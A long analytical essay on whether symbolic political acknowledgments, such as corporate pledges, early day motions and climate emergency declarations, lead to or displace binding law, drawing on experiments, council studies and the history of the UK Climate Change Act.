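In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether companies can head off strict laws with modest promises. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The result for activists is especially relevant to acknowledgments, because organised campaigners are harder for a legislature to ignore than a slightly less worried public, and a bill may have no one left working on it if they stop asking for it.

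In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported seeing the effect only when nearly all companies in an industry joined. In the published article, they instead describe the effects as strongest when every company joined. Both versions suggest that a promise by one firm is a poor way to prevent a law.

Later work casts doubt on how large the effect is. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste before giving their opinion of a bill to require refundable deposits on bottles. Reading about the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. It improved participants' views of the company's morals and credibility, but they were no more likely to follow its advice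 for or against the bill.

Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment so that opinion ought to move easily. It concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Most people have no firm view on them, and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this subject. Some participants read about Walmart's efforts, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and all participants saw arguments against regulation. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among those who read about Walmart than among those who did not, and it rose by about 5 points when the same people's answers were compared before and after. Both differences were small, and they were in the opposite direction to the drop in support that critics of voluntary action predict.

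The overall effect was small because two larger reactions largely cancelled out. Participants who read about Walmart thought the problem was already on its way to a solution, a belief associated with wanting regulation less. These participants also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with wanting it more. Kim and colleagues also repeated the test of an industry-wide programme and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on what they believed companies were doing, support fell by less than two points out of 100, and this drop was only marginally significant.

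In earlier legal research, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) considered whether a company's announcement of a new practice would make a law seem unnecessary or alert people to a problem that needed one. Its two studies covered practices on which people disagree politically, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The announcements could raise support for laws requiring the same practices of everyone, but the effect depended on the respondent's politics. Kim and colleagues, summarizing earlier findings, describe a moderate increase after commitments by individual firms, particularly among conservatives. One possible explanation is that conservatives who distrust regulation trust a company that says the change is affordable.

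The option to invest privately in climate-conscious funds seems to leave people's support for climate laws about the same. A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, described in Changemakr's *Sustainable investors more likely to engage on climate policy*, found that having this option did not erode support for regulation.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the French surveys and the nudge experiments comes from the different choices people were given. Someone might rate a lower speed limit at 2 out of 4, train travel for ministers at 4, and a package of the two at 3. The French researchers would record a one-point gain over the speed limit alone. If offered the two measures separately, the same person could accept train travel for ministers and refuse the speed limit, and the nudge researchers would record no support for it. Both findings can therefore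 be correct, even if the person's opinions never change.

Legislatures pass some acknowledgments together with binding rules and others on their own. A sense-of-Congress provision in a regulatory statute is part of a package, so the French result is the better guide to how people will receive it. A resolution that a legislature passes two years before anyone introduces a bill is closer to the nudge experiments, in which people could choose the easy measure without the hard one.

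The effect also depends on who acts and whether the action burdens them. The train rule inconveniences the people who are asking drivers to slow down, and Tallent and colleagues think this is why it supports a costly law where a mild promise by companies may weaken one. A company's promise instead signals to the public that the law is practicable and that its most likely opponent may not resist it. Legislators give up nothing by passing an ordinary resolution that a technology is dangerous, and their vote does not show that manufacturers could live with a rule. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators might include corporate endorsements when they inform the public, and a resolution that named companies willing to accept a binding standard could benefit in the same way.

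The number of companies that act matters because it affects whether a law still seems necessary. If one company stops using an insecticide, a law would still reach competitors that may be using it, but a law looks unnecessary once the whole industry has stopped. A resolution doesn't change any company's conduct, so it shouldn't affect the case for a law unless people mistake it for a solution. The French respondents who thought ministers travelling by train would do more for the climate than a speed limit show how easily people can make that mistake.

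The wording of an acknowledgment may therefore determine whether it raises or lowers demand for law. A text that states it has no legal effect and calls for a statute supplies roughly the correction that restored support for the carbon tax, while one that implies somebody is already dealing with the matter would encourage the mistake. This is a prediction from the nudge results, since no participants in these experiments read either kind of resolution.

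The effects are comparable in size when measured in standard deviations, which show how widely answers vary. The first French survey found gains of 0.12 to 0.56. The nudge reduced support for the carbon tax by about 0.3 across the experiments, and the Walmart material raised support for regulation by about 0.14. Effects of this size would not give majority support to a law that nearly everyone opposes, but they can turn a majority into a minority, as when support drops from 61 to 43 percent.

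### What legislators gain

Public opinion becomes law only through legislators, who may respond to different rewards. *Worth a Try?* (2025) tested whether American voters reward members of Congress for sponsoring bills that cannot pass. In the survey experiment, voters who shared the sponsor's party and position on the issue strongly rewarded sponsors of such bills. The reward was even greater among the kind of voters most likely to hear about these bills in real life, and data on real legislators showed the same pattern. This fits Mayhew's account of position-taking, at least for a politician's own supporters.

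Interest groups give similar rewards. Gelman's *Rewarding Dysfunction* examined every bill that reached the floor of Congress from 2003 to 2012, along with interest groups' scorecards and campaign advertisements. Majority parties brought up extreme bills that had no chance of becoming law because allied groups reliably supported members who did so. These bills were more politically valuable to members than other bills, and groups used them more often to praise legislators than to attack them. This gave parties a reason to spend floor time on a bill that would fail rather than one that might pass.

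Voters seem to reward actual achievement less. Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) report that constituents know little about how effective their representatives are, and that more effective lawmakers do no better in general elections. They considered whether voters disbelieve legislators' claims of credit or don't notice them. McLaughlin (2026), in *Electable Effectiveness*, adds that voters may define effectiveness differently. Some may want a representative who gets bills through Congress, while others may want federal money for the district or cooperation with the other party.

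The two sets of results are not directly comparable, so they don't show that a legislator gains more from a failed bill than from a successful one. Respondents in a survey experiment are all told what the legislator did, whereas most voters in an election don't know. To show that symbols draw effort away from lawmaking, researchers would have to tell similar voters about a resolution, a doomed bill and an enacted law on the same subject, and compare how much credit the sponsor received for each.

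According to LegBranch's *Honest messengers*, members of Congress vote on measures that have no chance of becoming law in much the same way as they vote when policy is at stake. A campaigner can therefore use a symbolic roll call to estimate how many votes a binding bill would attract. But a member with stable opinions would vote the same way both times anyway, so the similarity does not show that the symbolic vote committed anyone.

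Legislators may also lose interest in a problem when they think others are handling it. In *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, Druckman and Valdes (2019) ran an experiment in which US state legislators saw a message from a constituent. Some versions mentioned private politics, meaning attempts to change policy outside government, such as boycotting a company. Republican legislators who saw these versions were less likely to say they would take policy action or change their position. Legislators of both parties were less likely to engage with the constituent. Druckman and Valdes argue that this happens because legislators expect less credit for a change that companies have already made under pressure, and may feel less necessary.

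In this form of substitution, representatives put less work into a law, even if voters want it as much as before. It is uncertain whether a resolution has the same effect, because legislators get credit for resolutions they pass themselves. A state memorial to Congress may be a closer parallel. Legislators who pass one can tell constituents that the matter is now up to Congress, and might then be less willing to write a state law.

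### Testing a resolution directly

None of these experiments followed a legislature's resolution through the years when a law might be written. A better test would use real resolutions that few people have heard of. Researchers would randomly divide voters into three groups. They would tell the first that the legislature had passed the resolution, tell the second the same thing but add that no binding rule yet exists, and tell the third nothing. To avoid the ambiguity in the French surveys, they would ask about a specific bill separately from the resolution. They would also ask whether respondents were willing to write to their representative or give money to a campaign, and would repeat all the questions with the same people a year later.

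Such a test would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 percent, and more at the start if some dropped out before the second round. Even a clear result would have to be scaled down to reflect how many voters hear of a resolution. If only one in ten does, a five-point drop among those voters lowers support across the electorate by half a point.

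For most resolutions, the general public's reactions probably matter less than those of the few people certain to know about them, such as campaigners, lobbyists, officials and the members who voted. Malhotra and colleagues studied such people, as did Druckman and Valdes. In both studies, news that companies were acting, or were under pressure to act, reduced participants' interest in government action. Repeating those experiments with news of a resolution would be cheaper than surveying thousands of voters, and would test people closer to the decisions a bill depends on.

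## Statistical studies of what governments did after declaring

Local declarations of a climate emergency are the largest group of acknowledgments similar enough for researchers to compare. Darebin council in Melbourne, Australia, made the first on December 5, 2016. There were only 26 local declarations by the end of 2018 but 919 a year later, according to *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments’ Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021). ICLEI Oceania (2024), part of a worldwide network of local governments, counted 2,364 jurisdictions in 40 countries, including a few national governments. Most declared during the first rush, and *Crisis as catalyst?* (Hölscher and colleagues, 2025) found only 109 declarations made since 2022.

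A declaration is usually a council motion stating that there is a climate emergency and promising a plan, often with a target date for net zero emissions. It places no duty on residents or companies. Although councils are not parliaments and most of their climate work is not regulation, there are enough declarations for researchers to compare places that declared with places that did not, which is hardly possible with a few national resolutions.

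### Electric cars in German districts

The strongest of these studies uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in places that adopted a measure with the change in places that did not. Suppose that electric cars' share of new registrations rises from 3 percent before the declarations to 15 percent some years after in districts that declare an emergency, and from 2 to 13 percent in the others. The share grew by 12 points in the declaring districts and 11 elsewhere, so the estimated effect is 1 point. Comparing only the final shares would give 2 points, because it would ignore the declaring districts' 1-point head start. The method removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, such as income, but it assumes that both shares would have grown by the same amount if nobody had declared an emergency.

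Maennig and Rohde (2025), in *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?*, compared German districts with and without declarations from 2015 to 2023. They found no significant difference in electric car registrations and no evidence that declarations lead people to buy greener products, though their statistical test could have missed a small effect.

Many councils hoped their declarations would influence residents. When Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues analysed 300 declarations from 24 countries, greater public awareness of climate change was one of the most commonly intended results. Buying a car is among the larger climate decisions a household makes, so the German study of car purchases is a reasonable test of whether awareness changed behaviour. It is a poor test of whether declarations lead to binding rules, because a German district has no power to ban petrol cars.

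The main threat to this method is that something else may have happened in the declaring districts at the same time. Eckersley, Haupt and Kern (2025), in *Assessing the impact of Fridays for Future on climate policy and policymaking*, used interviews and documents to study 25 mid-sized German cities during and after the school strikes of 2019. They report that 46 German cities declared an emergency in 2019 and 2020, and that the strikers had pressed governments at all levels to do so. If the strikes also persuaded local people to buy more electric cars, that increase would have appeared in Maennig and Rohde's comparison as an effect of the declarations. This bias would make declarations look more effective than they were, so the absence of a detectable effect is more convincing than a positive result would have been.

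Eckersley and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for the by-product reading. All 25 cities changed how they made policy because of the strikers' pressure, for example by consulting the public more, and most adopted more ambitious climate policies. The researchers counted emergency declarations, like stricter emissions targets, as results of that pressure. The strikers had most influence in cities with young, growing and fairly wealthy populations that had not previously been climate leaders. They had less influence in cities that were already leaders, which had little room to go further, and in cities with poorer and older residents and a stronger far right. The study did not isolate the effect of the declarations, which may have helped to turn the pressure into policy. But a strong protest movement could by itself explain why a city had both a declaration and a stricter target.

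German declarations also differed in content. According to the research institute IÖW, many were rather soft, but a significant number came with concrete resolutions, such as a compulsory review of every municipal measure's effect on the climate. Such a review binds only the council's own officials. A study that groups these declarations with bare statements could miss an effect that only the more demanding ones have.

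### Plans in Victoria and Britain

By the end of 2022, 39 of the 79 councils in the Australian state of Victoria had declared an emergency. Aidt, in *Beyond the words*, summarises a study of these councils that appeared in May 2025. After declaring, 34 of the 39 wrote a dedicated climate plan. The researchers then looked for signs that the plans were "transformative", which they defined by five elements:

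- cutting emissions and adapting to climate change
- collaboration within and between councils
- protecting biodiversity
- acknowledging the knowledge and aspirations of Indigenous peoples
- considering justice and equity

Of the 38 plans analysed, 30 mentioned all five elements at least once. That is a generous standard, since a single sentence on each element meets it, and many of the mentions were brief. The plans concentrated on emissions and adaptation.

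The high follow-through rate, 34 of 39 councils (87 percent), counts against the view that councils declared an emergency and forgot about it. But the study did not cover the other 40 councils, so it cannot establish how many plans the declarations caused. If 30 of those had also written climate plans, the rate without a declaration would be 75 percent, and declaring could account for a difference of only 12 points. Of the 39 councils, 38 also belonged to regional climate alliances, which share knowledge and help with planning. The researchers concluded that alliances were important in making plans more ambitious, so they probably deserve some of the credit. Aidt calls the study "a vindication for campaigners" but lists whether emissions are falling among the questions it leaves unanswered.

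A second Victorian study, *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025), compared councils with and without declarations. It used a large language model to search more than 90 policy documents for signs of "climate emergency mode", a way of governing that treats climate change as an emergency. It found more of these signs among councils that had declared, and concluded that declarations influence policy and go beyond symbolism. The comparison does not justify that conclusion, because councils that already cared about the climate were more likely both to declare and to write ambitious policies. A council that has adopted the language of emergency may also repeat it in later documents without doing anything differently. It would be more informative to compare how each council's documents changed after its declaration with how other councils'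 documents changed over the same period.

Individual success stories are weaker evidence still. Darebin City Council's *Darebin's climate action* reports a 71 percent cut in emissions from the council's own operations under an earlier climate plan. That figure excludes residents' emissions, and there is no comparison with a similar council that made no declaration. Darebin was also unusually committed. In late 2024, it and neighbouring Yarra were the only councils that ICLEI Oceania knew of that had updated an emergency plan after the first one expired.

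In *UK: Political party 'declares war' on climate emergency declarations*, the campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration reports that more than 600 British councils have declared a climate emergency and that about 96 percent of the population lives in their areas. The few remaining councils are too unusual to show what the others would have done without declaring. *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* (Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser, 2021) describes an earlier study by Harvey-Scholes that found a correlation between declaring and having more ambitious or detailed plans for cutting emissions. However, the content of the declarations varied widely, and the correlation has the same weakness as the second Victorian study.

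Better data on British councils now exist, but they start too late to measure whether councils improved when they declared. Green Building reports that the campaign group Climate Emergency UK scored councils' climate action in 2023 and 2025, but most councils had declared in 2019 or soon after. The scores may be more useful for studying what happens when councils withdraw their declarations, which a handful have begun to rescind or review since early 2025. If declarations matter, councils that rescind them should do less afterwards than similar councils that keep them. Researchers would still have to allow for the changes in political control and the budget cuts that often lead councils to reconsider.

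### Why London boroughs declared

Howarth and colleagues interviewed 16 people with knowledge of British declarations about how they came about: five academics, six people from government or policy organisations and five from civil society groups. Between January 2019 and January 2020, 28 of London's 32 borough councils declared an emergency. According to the researchers' list, all 24 councils run by Labour or the Liberal Democrats declared, but only four of the eight run by Conservatives did. Comparing boroughs with and without declarations would therefore largely mean comparing parties.

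The interviewees most often attributed the declarations to local activism. One recalled packed public galleries when councils passed the motions. Others mentioned a wish to show up the national government and the example of the Mayor of London, who had declared an emergency in December 2018. The motions are so alike that Howarth and colleagues suspect many councils used a template or borrowed from Lambeth, the first borough to declare. One interviewee doubted that much thought had gone into the target dates.

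A council that copies its neighbour's motion reveals little about its own intentions, so its declaration is a weaker signal of what it will do. But copying could help researchers. If some boroughs declared only because a neighbouring borough had, and not because their own residents demanded it, their later behaviour would be better evidence of what a declaration does by itself. Nobody seems to have separated these London boroughs from the rest.

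Bromley was one of the four councils that did not declare, but its leaders set a net zero target of 2029, a year earlier than most of the boroughs that had declared, and said they preferred action to words. Such targets are hard to compare, since some cover only a council's own emissions and others a whole area. In the other three, Barnet, Bexley and Havering, motions to declare failed in July 2019, and a Barnet councillor argued that Parliament's declaration for the whole country was enough. These three make a poor comparison group because their motions did not fail by chance; the majority on each council did not want a declaration. One policy specialist thought that nearly every borough was doing more about the climate than before, whether or not it had declared.

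Interviewees disagreed about whether declaring committed a council to anything. Several called the declarations statements of intent or political gestures. But one person from a civil society group wondered if some councils had refused to declare because a declaration "could hold them to doing something about it". If councillors do think this way, declarations work partly by committing councils publicly, and the councils that most need that commitment avoid declaring.

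Even a sincere council may be unable to do what it has declared. One interviewee from a policy organisation said that "the city authority just doesn't have the levers" to reach net zero. Another said that legislation, policy and investment would have to follow, and that councils did not know exactly what emissions they produced. Many of the London motions ended by asking the national government for powers and money, much as an American state memorial asks Congress to act. A parliament that acknowledges a problem can pass a law about it, so the weak results from councils may understate what a national acknowledgment could do. But a council can write a plan and change its own purchasing without anyone's permission, and passing a law is much harder than doing either.

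### Inventories, staff and climate plans

Hölscher and colleagues argue that judging declarations by step-by-step policy progress misses their more diffuse effects on institutions. They propose looking at the capacities cities gain for changing how they are governed. This is a reasonable objection to counting plans or cars, and researchers can test whether gaining those capacities changes what happens afterwards.

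A 2025 study of American cities tested the effects of two such gains, completing an inventory of the whole community's emissions and employing staff dedicated to sustainability. *Do municipal efforts ‘move the needle’ in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* combined estimates of each city's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 2010 and 2015 with surveys of what the cities had done, and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effects. Completing an inventory led to a significant fall in emissions from fuel burned in homes, even within this fairly short period.

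An inventory helps officials see where emissions come from and so what a programme should target, though it is not a rule and cuts no emissions directly. The London interviewee said councils lacked this kind of knowledge. Access to information is one sign of regulatory capacity, so the result suggests that an acknowledgment may achieve more if it comes with an order to measure the problem. However, cities choose whether to complete an inventory, and those that did may have been about to cut emissions anyway. The finding also applies to homes rather than a city's total emissions, and the reported benefit comes from inventories, not staff.

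The American and German studies used the same method but reached different results, one for a practical step and the other for a declaration. The difference may come from the outcomes or the countries rather than from any advantage of practical steps over declarations, because one study measured emissions from homes in American cities and the other measured car registrations in German districts. A direct test would measure the same outcome over time in cities that declared an emergency, cities that completed an inventory, cities that did both and cities that did neither.

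A formal plan may add less than an inventory. Adam Millard-Ball's 2012 study of Californian cities found that those with climate plans did more to cut emissions than those without, but found little evidence that the plans were the reason. Residents' concern for the environment seemed to explain both the plans and the action, so the plans largely listed what the cities would have done anyway. Similarly, even if declarations caused some of the 34 Victorian plans, those plans may have had little effect of their own.

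Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues found the same kind of self-selection in the text of the declarations. The three most common reasons given for declaring were the local government's previous environmental work, political positioning, and pressure from civil society, all of which could produce climate action without a declaration. The researchers concluded that the declarations did not lead to radically different responses to climate change, although they gave residents a standard to hold their councils to.

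### Symbolic and consequential votes in Congress

Studies of councils compare different governments, but researchers can also compare how the same legislators vote when a vote is symbolic and when it is consequential. LegBranch's *Honest messengers* examines votes on the final passage of bills during the Obama presidency. It divides them by whether the bill had a credible chance of becoming law, based on which party controlled each institution and how far the bill had already progressed. The 2010 House vote on the Affordable Care Act was credible because the Senate had passed the bill and the President wanted to sign it, but the January 2011 House vote to repeal the Act was not, because Democrats held the Senate and the White House.

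The researchers estimated each member's political position from the credible votes alone and then from all the votes together, and the two sets of estimates were very similar. They repeated the exercise for the Eisenhower years, when both parties had liberal and conservative members, and again found no systematic difference. Party discipline in today's polarised Congress is therefore unlikely to fully explain the similarity.

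The results are similar partly because the second set of votes includes the first. Comparing credible votes directly with hopeless ones would have been a harder test. The method also measures members' general positions, not whether they keep to them on a particular bill. A few defections would barely change the overall pattern but could defeat a bill in a close vote.

The study suggests that most members mean what they say in a symbolic vote, rather than supporting popular causes only when nothing depends on the vote. But a sincere vote can still have no effect. Republicans were presumably sincere in their dozens of votes to repeal the Affordable Care Act, and the Act remained in force. To show that a symbolic vote had an effect, researchers would need to find members who changed their position because of it, or a bill that reached the floor because the earlier vote had shown enough support.

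These votes were also on bills, and members could be blamed for supporting a bill's legal text, so the result may not apply to resolutions that only describe a problem.

### How often popular early day motions led to a law

Early day motions provide a rough check on how often a widely supported acknowledgment is followed by the law it called for. The ten most-signed motions between 1989 and 2019 in Holden Bates's count cover eight subjects.

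| Subject | Signatures | What followed in UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Peace between India and Pakistan | 503 | No UK law needed |
| Make Poverty History | 455 | No specific UK law requested |
| Climate change | 416 | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| First aid in schools | 416 | English state schools had to teach first aid from 2020 |
| BBC World Service | 408 | No matching Act |
| Elections in Sierra Leone (two motions) | 402 and 387 | No UK law needed |
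| Post Office card accounts (two motions) | 398 and 392 | No matching Act |
| Warm homes and energy conservation | 396 | Warm Homes and Energy Conservation Act 2000 |

A closely matching Act followed only two of the ten motions within about three years. That success rate is misleading because most of the motions did not seek new law. In *Make Poverty History In 2005 Campaign* (2004), for example, MPs asked the government to use its influence in the G8 and the European Union to secure debt relief, fairer trade and more aid. MPs also opposed abolishing the Post Office card account, which let people collect benefits at post offices. Ministers could decide the account's future through a contract, and they later agreed to keep such an account, so these MPs largely got what they wanted without a statute.

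Legislation was the obvious remedy for climate change, cold homes and first aid in schools. Parliament acted promptly on the first two. It did not require schools to teach first aid until nearly thirty years after the motion, so the motion is unlikely to have been the cause. Three cases are too few to estimate how often Parliament acts promptly after a motion, and these may not be typical because they were the most popular motions of three decades.

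In both successful cases, somebody had also written a proposal, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would lead one to expect. The warm homes motion shared its name with a bill from the same parliamentary session, and the climate motion referred to a bill that MPs had already presented. More than half of all MPs signed each motion, even though ministers do not normally sign. With that much support, the bills might have passed without a motion. The signatures may have helped by showing ministers that the support existed, but they could equally have been a by-product of it.

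The warm homes law was also modest. It required ministers to adopt a strategy for reducing fuel poverty (being unable to afford adequate heating) but imposed no new duty on landlords or energy companies. A less popular motion, Mark Lazarowicz's *Climate Change And Sustainable Energy Bills* (2005), attracted 336 signatures and supported bills to encourage small-scale energy generation and to make utility companies supply heat from renewable sources. Parliament similarly weakened Lazarowicz's bill before passing it in 2006, leaving out the obligation on utilities to supply renewable heat, which would have been the clearest duty on companies. A count of laws that followed motions would still include it as a success.

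Some observers think signing motions replaces more useful work. Suri's news report on the poverty motion, *How to Agree But Not Act* (2005), noted that a majority of MPs had signed it but had not voted to take action. The Labour MP Derek Twigg, in *Why I don't sign EDMs*, calls signing "a displacement activity" for writing to ministers, asking questions in Parliament or proposing amendments to bills. Signing takes little time away from that work, so his criticism is more plausible if MPs sign to satisfy constituents who would otherwise keep asking them to do something harder.

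Researchers could test this on a larger sample. PoliticsHome counted 452 motions with more than 200 signatures, few enough to read in full. For each motion that asked for a UK law, researchers could check whether Parliament passed a matching one within five years and whether a bill already existed when MPs began to sign. They would also need to compare these with bills that had similar support from MPs but no popular motion. If those bills became law just as often, the motions probably had little effect.

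## Climate: parliamentary statements and the laws that did or did not follow

Britain's climate motion of 2005 is the strongest case for the precursor hypothesis, because the Climate Change Act followed it within about three years. *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Neil Carter and Mike Childs, gives the fullest account. Carter is a political scientist, while Childs helped to organise the campaign behind the motion and still worked for the environmental group Friends of the Earth when they wrote the article. Their account is unusually detailed because it draws on internal campaign reports and interviews with people involved, but Childs had an obvious reason to think well of the campaign.

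### Motion 178 and the Climate Change Act

The idea for the law came from a conversation in a stairwell at the group's London offices in late 2004. Bryony Worthington, a climate campaigner there, had noticed that British emissions were no longer falling, even though the government had promised to cut carbon dioxide by 20 percent by 2010. Worthington also thought a target for a single year was the wrong kind. If a country that emits 100 units a year must reach 80 in the tenth year, it can cut 2 units every year and emit 890 over the decade. It would also meet the target by doing nothing for nine years and then making the whole cut, but would emit 980. Worthington wanted a carbon budget, which would limit total emissions over several years.

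Early in 2005 Martyn Williams, the group's parliamentary campaigner, wrote a two-page draft bill. It required 3 percent annual cuts in carbon dioxide emissions and yearly reports to Parliament, and ministers would lose pay for repeated failure. The campaigners did not specify how to make the cuts or rule out nuclear power, because doing either could have lost them supporters. Three MPs, one from each of the three largest parties, presented the bill on April 7, a month before a general election.

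After the election the same three MPs led early day motion 178. Its signatories agreed that climate change was "a threat to civilisation" and hoped for a bill that would deliver the annual 3 percent cuts. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, rejected the need for a law in a television interview with Thom Yorke, the singer who had launched the campaign.

Friends of the Earth used the motion to organise pressure on individual MPs. Its local groups collected postcards from constituents, and about 200 usually seemed to be enough to get an MP to sign. UK Parliament (2005) lists the signatures with their dates, so the growth in support can be compared with political events.

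| Date | MPs who had signed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 13, 2005 | 215 | Campaigners publicise details of the proposed law |
| Early December 2005 | about 300 | David Cameron becomes Conservative leader |
| September 1, 2006 | 380 | Cameron and the Liberal Democrats call for a bill |
| Mid-October 2006 | 398 | The government announces legislation |
| November 15, 2006 | 412 | The Queen's Speech includes a climate bill |

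The final 412 MPs made up 64 percent of the House of Commons and a majority of every party in it. The total was slightly below Holden Bates's count because a few MPs withdrew.

Cameron made the environment central to his effort to change the Conservatives' harsh image. Gordon Brown, the Labour chancellor who hoped to become prime minister, invited environmental groups to Downing Street within weeks of Cameron's election. David Miliband, who became environment secretary in 2006, at first preferred a scheme of personal carbon allowances. On September 1, Cameron shared a platform with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill. Miliband said privately that Labour could not be seen as "the only party not supporting this idea", and he announced legislation within six weeks.

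The government's draft bill, published in March 2007, required a 60 percent cut in emissions by 2050. Campaigners wanted 80 percent, the inclusion of aviation and shipping, and binding annual targets. MPs again used an early day motion to press for a stronger bill, and 260 of them signed the motion, UK Parliament's *Climate Change Bill* (2008), although five later withdrew. Ministers accepted the 80 percent target in October 2008, after the new Committee on Climate Change recommended it. They also made provision for aviation and shipping but refused the annual targets. MPs approved the bill by 463 votes to 3.

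The Act requires ministers to set a legally binding carbon budget for each five-year period. It also added regulatory capacity by creating the independent committee, now called the Climate Change Committee, which has its own staff and money, advises on each budget and reports on progress. But the main duties fall on ministers, not on companies, and the committee cannot punish anyone. *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Grantham Research Institute, 2018) found that the Act also set no deadline for the government to publish its plans for meeting a budget, and recommended adding one. The High Court has provided some enforcement, ruling in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans did not satisfy the Act, and ministers had to rewrite them.

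### How much the motion contributed

Carter and Childs attribute the law to the campaign and also to stronger scientific evidence, the 2005 G8 summit, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, the Stern Report on the economics of climate change, growing media coverage, Britain's disappointing emissions, pressure from businesses, Cameron's strategy and Miliband's appointment. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, put more weight on this combination, in which campaigners and politicians used a policy window that stayed open for several years. Progress was also faster than the campaign's organisers had planned, which suggests that other forces were probably helping. In late 2004 the organisers hoped for a law by 2010, but a year later they had to bring their targets forward.

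People outside Friends of the Earth also gave it credit. Miliband publicly acknowledged its part on the day of the Queen's Speech, and the BBC's political editor described a campaign that ministers first dismissed and then gradually accepted. However, they were praising the whole campaign, which included concerts, reports, postcards and lobbying as well as the motion.

The dates of the signatures suggest that the number of signatories alone did not persuade the government. Nearly three quarters of the eventual signatories had signed before Cameron became leader of the opposition, and 380 had signed by the summer recess of 2006, but ministers still had not promised a bill. They agreed to one soon after Cameron endorsed the idea. Only 18 more MPs signed between his endorsement and the government's announcement, all in the three days after Parliament returned in October.

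The motion may still have made Cameron's endorsement safer, because he could see that many Conservative MPs had already signed it. The campaigners had also said they planned for MPs to push their own leaders. But Friends of the Earth lobbied people close to Cameron directly as well, and nobody has established which had more influence.

Party competition can produce binding law even when a party does not believe what it says. Carter (2016), in *The coalition’s climate and energy policy*, quotes Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader who later governed alongside the Conservatives, on a conversation with George Osborne, Cameron's chancellor. According to Clegg, Osborne did not believe in the green agenda and explained that "we had to say all this stuff in Opposition". If that is accurate, some of the Conservative support in 2006 was insincere. That support still helped to produce a binding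 law, because Labour did not want to look less green than its rivals and had the power to legislate.

The motion explains why there was a bill better than it explains what was in it. Its most specific request, annual cuts of 3 percent, was dropped. The five-year budgets matched the original idea of Worthington, who had by then joined the government team drafting the bill. The independent committee appeared in a model bill that Cameron published in October 2006. The Hmong case was the reverse, since the acknowledgment best explained one line of the law.

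Signing motion 178 did not commit every MP to supporting the Act, either. The Ecologist's *Why Lilley voted against climate action* names five Conservatives who voted against the Act or acted as tellers, the MPs who count the votes, for the opposing side. Three of them, Ann Widdecombe, Philip Davies and Peter Lilley, had signed the motion. Lilley signed on October 16, 2006, when the government had already announced legislation.

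More signatories missed the first important vote on the bill. A Labour MP's motion, UK Parliament's *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]* (2008), records that the bill passed its second reading in June 2008 by 344 votes to 3, with far less than a third of Conservative MPs voting for it. Since more than half of them had signed motion 178, at least one Conservative MP in six had signed it but did not vote for the bill in June. This is limited evidence of broken commitments because, according to ConservativeHome (2008), party leaders supported the bill but, fearing a rebellion, imposed only a one-line whip, which leaves MPs free to miss the vote. Most Conservatives voted for the bill in October.

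Friends of the Earth had used much the same methods in earlier campaigns on home energy, traffic and cold homes, with less success. Those campaigns had fewer resources and faced less favourable politics. They also sought private members' bills, which backbench MPs introduce and governments can easily block. The evidence is consistent with the motion having made a law somewhat more likely, and perhaps earlier, by giving a well-prepared campaign a public count of its supporters. It does not suggest that the motion would have achieved this without Cameron.

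### The emergency declarations of 2019

The House of Commons declared an "environment and climate emergency" on May 1, 2019, when it agreed to a Labour motion without a vote. Eight weeks later, Britain had a binding target of net zero emissions by 2050. Based on those dates alone, this might seem a better case for the precursor hypothesis than motion 178.

The other explanation is that the government was already considering a tougher target before the debate. According to Hansard's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019), the business secretary, Greg Clark, told MPs that the government had commissioned advice on one from the Committee on Climate Change, which would publish it the next day. Ministers had requested that advice in October 2018. "We did not ask for that advice in order to ignore it," Clark said. The Grantham Research Institute had also written in April 2018 that the Act would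 probably need supplementing by 2020, for example with a net zero target.

In the motion, MPs had called for net zero *before* 2050. The committee recommended reaching it *by* 2050, and the government adopted the committee's date. This is weak evidence that ministers followed the advice rather than the motion, since a law shaped mainly by the motion would more likely have set an earlier deadline.

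Other requests in the motion fit the same pattern. MPs asked for urgent proposals within six months to restore the natural environment and create an economy without waste. The government introduced an Environment Bill that October, within the deadline, but Clark had said in the debate that ministers were already planning it. When a Labour MP asked what powers the House had to make the government carry out the motion, the Speaker pointed to the ordinary scrutiny of government, "otherwise known as continuing debate".

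The declaration might have sped up the change. Ministers proposed the new target about six weeks after receiving the advice, whereas they took more than a year over the committee's advice on the carbon budget for 2038 to 2042. Two other things could explain the hurry. Theresa May announced her resignation as prime minister in late May 2019 and had little time left to establish a legacy. Extinction Rebellion protesters and striking schoolchildren had put climate change at the top of the news that spring, and one MP thanked both groups in the debate. The protests could have led to both the declaration and the faster law, even if the declaration had no effect on the law.

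Ministers could respond quickly because the Act of 2008 had already created an expert body to recommend a target and given them the power to change the target by order, without a new Act. A legislature that declares an emergency without such arrangements would have to create them first. A decade earlier, in October 2009, 45 MPs had signed UK Parliament's *Climate Change (No. 2)* (2009), which recognised "that there is a climate emergency" and called for a much lower concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but no matching law followed.

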